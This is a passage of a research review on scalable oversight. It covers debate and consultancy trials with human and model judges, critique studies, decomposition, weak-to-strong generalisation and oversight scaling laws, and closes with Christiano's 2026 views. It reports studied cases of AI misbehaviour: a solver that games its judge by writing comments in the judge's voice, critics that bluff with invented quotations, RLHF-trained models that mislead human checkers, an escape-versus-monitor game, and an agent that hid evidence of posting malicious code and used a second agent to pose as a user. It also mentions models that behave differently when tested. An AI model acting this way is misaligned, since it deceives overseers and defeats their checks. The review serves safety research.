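Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technical topics that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Each judge picked one of two statements about a topic, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the judges began with a false belief about the topic in general. The debaters' only advantage was that they knew more, since they had no documents hidden from the judge.

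The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, while the judge asks it questions. Consultancy stands in for ordinary human feedback, where nobody argues the other side.

| Judges | Correct before | Correct after | Significant change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, after a consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
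| Groups of people, by majority vote after a debate | 43.1% | 62.5% | Yes |
| Groups of people, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B, after a debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Debate improved people's accuracy and consultancy didn't, but the result is weaker than it looks. The people who read debates started below the 50% expected from guessing, so more than half of their gain only brought them up to chance. The percentages are consistent with 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it. With a sample this small, their true accuracy after a debate could be from a little under 50% to about 68%.

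Voting raised accuracy further, which suggests that the judges' mistakes were at least partly independent. Discussing a debate in small groups did not raise accuracy, which was 63.0% beforehand and 62.2% afterwards. A developer with several human judges might therefore get more accurate judgments by counting their votes than by asking them to reach agreement.

Judges were also more accurate when they were confident. Those who read debates gave the correct verdict 61.3% of the time overall, and 75.0% of the time when they reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100. An AI could train on these confident verdicts alone, but they made up only 27.6% of the total, and the AI would get no feedback on the questions people found hardest.

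Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on a subject about which people already had strong opinions. They asked people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, and were less often persuaded to abandon a true answer. Debate reduced overconfidence among the sceptics, but it helped them less than it helped people with mainstream views, even though the sceptics most needed correcting. Irving and colleagues' worry about belief bias would suggest this result.

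Earlier trials mostly gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people debate questions about long stories, and found that short debates didn't make human judges more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues gave the debaters the whole story and the judge only what the debaters quoted from it. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4.

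Khan and colleagues reported the best-known positive result in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Judges answered questions about a story they could not read, after a debate between AI models that could read and quote it. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly, compared with 60% without a debate. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

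Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate helps less when the judge can read the story too. Some of Khan and colleagues' gain therefore probably came from debaters finding the relevant passage, rather than from judges getting better at checking arguments. A person supervising a very capable AI may instead see all of its work but be unable to tell whether it is right. The trial by Carro and colleagues is closer to this situation, and its gains were much smaller.

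### Debates and critiques with model judges

Debate had no consistent effect on the model judges in the table. These judges are also poor stand-ins for uninformed people, since most could answer correctly before the debate. Carro and colleagues tried to fix this by instructing some models to hold false beliefs about the topic. Under these instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the correct statement 13% of the time before a debate and 8% after it. But a model may resist a good argument because it is following the instruction to hold a false belief, and a misinformed person has no such instruction to follow.

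The mix of models on a panel also affected how its judges changed their answers. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and an incorrect one 8.6% of the time. On panels that mixed several models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and an incorrect one 27.8% of the time. This is a concern for HCH, in which every adviser is a copy of the same person, although nobody has run the same comparison with human copies.

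Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a model judge. They paired five stronger models with weaker judges on programming problems and coloured-grid puzzles. The stronger model proposed an answer, a second copy wrote a response agreeing or disagreeing with reasons, and the judge decided whether the answer was correct. They scored the judge with an average that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

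With three of the five pairs, debate beat consultancy by about 14 to 16 points. With the other two, it made no difference. It helped when two conditions held:

- The critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.
- The judge checked what the critic had claimed and didn't just take it as testimony.

Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairs. Those judges checked answers much less often once a critic was involved, even though the critic knew no more than they did. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. They also note that the three successful pairs were the most capable, so general ability might explain part of the difference.

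Debate helped mostly by getting judges to approve fewer wrong answers. In the successful pairs, it cut that approval rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed how often judges rejected right answers. This is useful for training, because an AI rewarded for wrong answers learns to give more of them. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so one independent critique provided nearly all the benefit of a debate.

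Elasky and colleagues also cite two studies in which human evaluators found more flaws when they could read a model's critique: a 2022 study of summaries by Saunders and others, and a 2024 study of computer code by McAleese and others. The models sometimes invented problems, however. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models write better critiques but produce work that is harder to criticise. Whether critiques keep helping therefore depends on whether models' critiques improve faster than their work becomes harder to criticise.

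Google DeepMind researchers had found less support for debate in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They used model judges on tasks including maths, programming, logic and reading. Debate did better than consultancy when the consultant had to argue for a randomly chosen answer. But it did not consistently beat a judge answering alone, except when the debaters could see a text the judge couldn't. Elasky and colleagues' conditions might account for some of those null results, but the two studies used different kinds of debate, so the comparison is only suggestive.

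### Splitting a judgement into steps

Researchers have run far fewer human trials of decomposition than of debate, and the main ones are several years old. Ought, a research non-profit, tested a version of decomposition in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). Its researchers wrote short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw a single step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether that step was sound.

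Participants did expose some of the arguments for false claims, because at least one step looked implausible even out of context. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought concluded that the method was brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. The earlier calculation about long chains of reasoning assumed that a person gets each step right 99% of the time. If people disagree about a single step in an argument about a film review, 99% is optimistic, and outvoting the errors will take many more copies.

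OpenAI had more success with *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A model summarised short sections of a book, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. Human labellers gave feedback on individual steps, so they could train the model without reading entire books. People who had read the books rated about 5% of the final summaries as highly as the average summary written by a person. Many of the rest read more like lists of events than coherent accounts. This resembles Wei Dai's concern about the translator, since what makes a story coherent may not be visible in any one section.

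### What happens when an AI trains against its judge

In the trials so far, the judge mostly faced systems that had not adapted to that particular judge. But during training, the AI can try thousands of answers and learn which ones the judge likes. When an AI learns to exploit errors in its reward instead of doing the task, researchers call this reward hacking.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured this with a model judge. They trained a solver, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, on difficult maths problems and rewarded it whenever the judge accepted its solution. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. The researchers kept the true answers out of training and used them only for monitoring.

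Without a critic, the solver's accuracy rose to 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. The solver had learned to write comments in the judge's voice, as if the judge had already reached a verdict. About 90% of its answers contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The researchers then added a critic, which earned more the less the judge believed the solver. The same model learned both roles. Accuracy rose to 74.7% and stayed there. A solver trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered

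(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

or 45% of the difference between training on the judge alone and training on the truth. Kenton and colleagues think the stability matters more than the extra two points. On a task without an answer key, a developer would have no way of knowing when accuracy had peaked, and so no way of knowing when to stop.

The critic could hack the judge too. In early runs with no length limit, it wrote very long critiques and won almost every time because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to this by default unless developers restrict the debaters, as they did by capping critiques at 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic began to bluff and made up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply undid some of the damage.

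Instructions had little effect compared with the rewards from debate. The critic had standard instructions to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway. In another test, the solver had an instruction to give wrong answers, but it learned to ignore this instruction because correct solutions were easier to defend.

Another result bears on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The researchers gave the critic the true answers and rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, but it improved slowly. It did learn to recognise correct solutions accurately when rewarded only for that. The critic could therefore learn which solutions were correct without learning to convince the judge, possibly because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent.

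The good result may not transfer easily to other settings. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and others, in which the solver's accuracy also rose but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. That experiment used easier problems, most of which the model could already solve. Both experiments used maths problems and had models as judges. A persuasive wrong answer may be harder to refute on a question such as which of two transit systems would serve a city better.

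Human judges can be exploited in the same way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained language models with standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, then gave people a few minutes to check the models' answers to programming problems and questions about long texts. After training, the models convinced people more often but weren't correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the texts and 18 for the programs. Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone, but the training rewarded answers that looked right, and these were easier to produce than correct answers when the judge had little time.

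Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that this will happen whenever an AI trains on human approval. A made-up example illustrates why. Suppose an AI makes 100 mistakes, of which 80 are obvious and 20 are subtle. A reviewer catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, or 74 in total. If training removes exactly the mistakes the reviewer caught, this is what a second and third review would find:

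| Review | Obvious mistakes | Subtle mistakes | Share the reviewer catches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 80 | 20 | 74% |
| Second | 8 | 18 | 35% |
| Third | 0.8 | 16.2 | 14% |

The AI has improved a great deal, with 17 mistakes left out of 100. But a developer who measured the reviewer at the start and still trusted the 74% figure would think that only about one mistake in four was getting past the reviewer, when the real figure was six in seven. An error model for a judge therefore goes out of date as the AI trains on that judge's verdicts. The example assumes that training introduces no new mistakes. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that training can also make the remaining mistakes more convincing.

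Bowkis and colleagues add two reasons for concern about AI systems that do safety research. The systems' mistakes may not resemble human ones, so a reviewer's experience with colleagues may not help find them. The systems may also base their conclusions on arguments that no human can evaluate. Bowkis and colleagues argue these points rather than test them, but the trials with both kinds of judge also give reason for concern.

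### Training a strong model on weak labels

Debate and critiques try to improve the judge's verdicts. Weak-to-strong generalisation accepts poor verdicts and relies on the AI to see past them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed a way to study this with current models. A small model plays the part of the human supervisor and a large one plays the part of the superhuman AI:

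1. Train the small model on correct answers, and have it label a new set of questions.
2. Train the large model on those labels, mistakes included.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

The performance gap recovered compares the three:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student gets 75%, and a copy of the student trained on correct answers gets 90%. The student has recovered (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or half, of the gap between the supervisor and the copy. A student that reproduced all its supervisor's answers, including the errors, would also get 60% and recover none of the gap.

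A large student model can outperform its only teacher because it has already learned a great deal from its original training on text. The teacher's labels only need to indicate which task it should do. Similarly, someone fluent in French who received a badly marked set of translations would still realise that the job was to translate, and could then do it better than the marker.

Burns and colleagues found that strong models usually outperformed the weaker models that supervised them. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 when supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2. This result required an extra term in the training objective. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes this term as reinforcing the strong model's confidence in its own predictions. Those predictions could then differ from doubtful labels.

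Students did much worse on the task closest to value learning, predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, where they typically recovered only about 10% of the gap. A model may represent what counts as a correct translation much more clearly than what counts as a better answer, which would leave less for weak labels to elicit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues might say that preferences of this kind have no single correct ranking for a model to find.

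The 45% in the debate experiment is not comparable with these figures, because Kenton and colleagues used a solver trained on the judge's verdicts as their baseline, rather than the judge's own ability. The judge could solve 66.7% of the problems. From that baseline, training without a critic recovered about 56% of the gap at its peak, and training with one recovered about 76%.

The larger question is whether a small model is a fair substitute for a person. Suppose a supervisor mislabels one question in five. If the mistakes are random, a student can't predict them and does best to give the right answer every time. If the supervisor always gets the same recognisable kind of question wrong, a student can match the labels perfectly by learning the mistake. People's errors, such as belief bias, are often systematic in this way.

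Future models will also learn a lot about how people err from enormous amounts of human writing. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that such a model might easily learn to predict what a human supervisor would say instead of learning the task. Christiano and colleagues called this a human simulator in their report on the diamond. GPT-4 had probably learned little about GPT-2's errors, so it was less likely to imitate its supervisor in this way. Burns and colleagues also advise caution because their strong models' original training had already included human-level work on the test tasks. Nobody will be able to supply a superhuman AI with examples of superhuman work.

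Later research has mostly tried to explain the effect or to improve the supervisor. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) asks how a student that gets 60% of questions right can train on a teacher that gets 70% right and end up at 75%. This makes sense if the two know different things, because the student can add the teacher's knowledge to its own. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, students tended to gain more when their mistakes were less like their teacher's. The paper also found that models' mistakes become more alike as models get more capable. If this continues, the method will become less effective as developers' need for it grows.

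*EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2024) combined several weak supervisors, each of which focused on what the previous ones had got wrong. The supervisors learned from easy questions and then labelled hard ones, as people may have to do for a superhuman AI. The combined supervisors improved by up to 6% and their students by up to about 3%, so roughly half of the improvement did not carry over to the students. The supervisors were all models, so the experiments don't show whether a student would overcome a human supervisor's errors.

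### Wider gaps in ability

Most trials pair a judge with a system only somewhat more capable. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) asked what happens as the gap widens. They had language models play four games in which a weaker overseer tries to stop a stronger opponent. In the first, a judge tries to pick the truthful side in a debate. In the second, an inspector looks for a flaw deliberately hidden in a computer program. The third is the party game Mafia, in which villagers try to identify a secret killer. The fourth simulates a crisis at an AI company, where one model tries to escape and another monitors it.

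They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. If the overseer's rating at a game is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer has a 50% chance of winning against an equally rated opponent and about a 9% chance against one rated 400 points higher. These ratings measure skill at one game, which may rise quickly or slowly with a model's general ability. In debate, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. When the game was hiding flaws in code, by contrast, general ability helped the saboteur more than the inspector. More capable saboteurs were more likely to write a flaw that worked, but they were no better at hiding it.

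Engels and colleagues then considered a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which goes on to oversee the next. Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling have a similar structure. Every link has to hold, so the chances multiply. Suppose the rules of a game give the overseer a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and skill rises point for point with ability on both sides. Supervising a system 400 points more capable would use up the whole advantage:

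| Links in the chain | Overseer's advantage at each link | Chance that each link holds | Chance that all hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 300 | 85% | 52% |

Adding a link to the chain of overseers helps at first because each overseer faces a smaller gap, but further links create more chances to fail. Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability, using the best number of links for each game. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other three games. All four rates were lower for stronger opponents.

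Debate leads partly because of its rules, since a judge who picks between two sides at random will be right half the time. Engels and colleagues also assumed that the debaters really oppose each other, but note that advanced systems might cooperate to fool the judge. The overseers were all models, and the games are crude versions of the problems they represent. The success rates are therefore best read as a comparison between games, not as a forecast. Even so, a method that fails about half the time in its most favourable game would be a poor basis for trusting a system that could do serious harm.

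### Christiano's view in November 2026

Christiano is now much less hopeful about the near future than he was in his early essays. In the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks in Toronto, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He has put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

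Field reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, who hosted the lectures, described human feedback as a temporary measure. Human feedback rewards a system for scoring highly on a task, which isn't the same as wanting to help. Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. An AI agent had posted malicious code to a public software site to complete a challenge, and the people who maintained the software stood in its way. The agent hid evidence of what it had done and set up a second agent to pose as an ordinary user and vouch for the code. The maintainers didn't know that this user was an AI, whereas a judge in a debate knows which statements come from the AI systems.

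Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Christiano also said AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and adjust to what they think the evaluator is looking for. This is a problem for all the evidence about weak judges. If a system behaves well whenever it recognises a trial, a judge who catches its mistakes in trials may still miss them elsewhere.

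In an interview later that month, *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano as still thinking that fixing reward hacking and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control. The remaining hope is that AI systems will work out a solution themselves as they improve.

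People would then have to judge research they couldn't have done, which is the situation Bowkis and colleagues warn about. *Training AI to do alignment research* is more optimistic. It argues that graders don't need to know the right answers, as long as they can recognise when an AI takes a sensible step towards finding them, such as changing its mind in response to evidence. The essay compares graders to sweepers in curling, who guide a stone that is already moving. Developers could choose practice questions on which graders have no strong opinions, then test the trained AI by asking it to predict discoveries made after its training data ends.

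The essay accepts that this would fail with an AI that was already trying to deceive its graders. A commenter worried that even an honest AI could produce bad research that is hard to tell from good research. They had found this when using language models for maths and unusual algorithms, where finding and fixing the mistakes seemed to take longer than doing the work from scratch. The essay's author replied that an AI trained to look for subtle mistakes would find them if humans had noticed such mistakes during its training.
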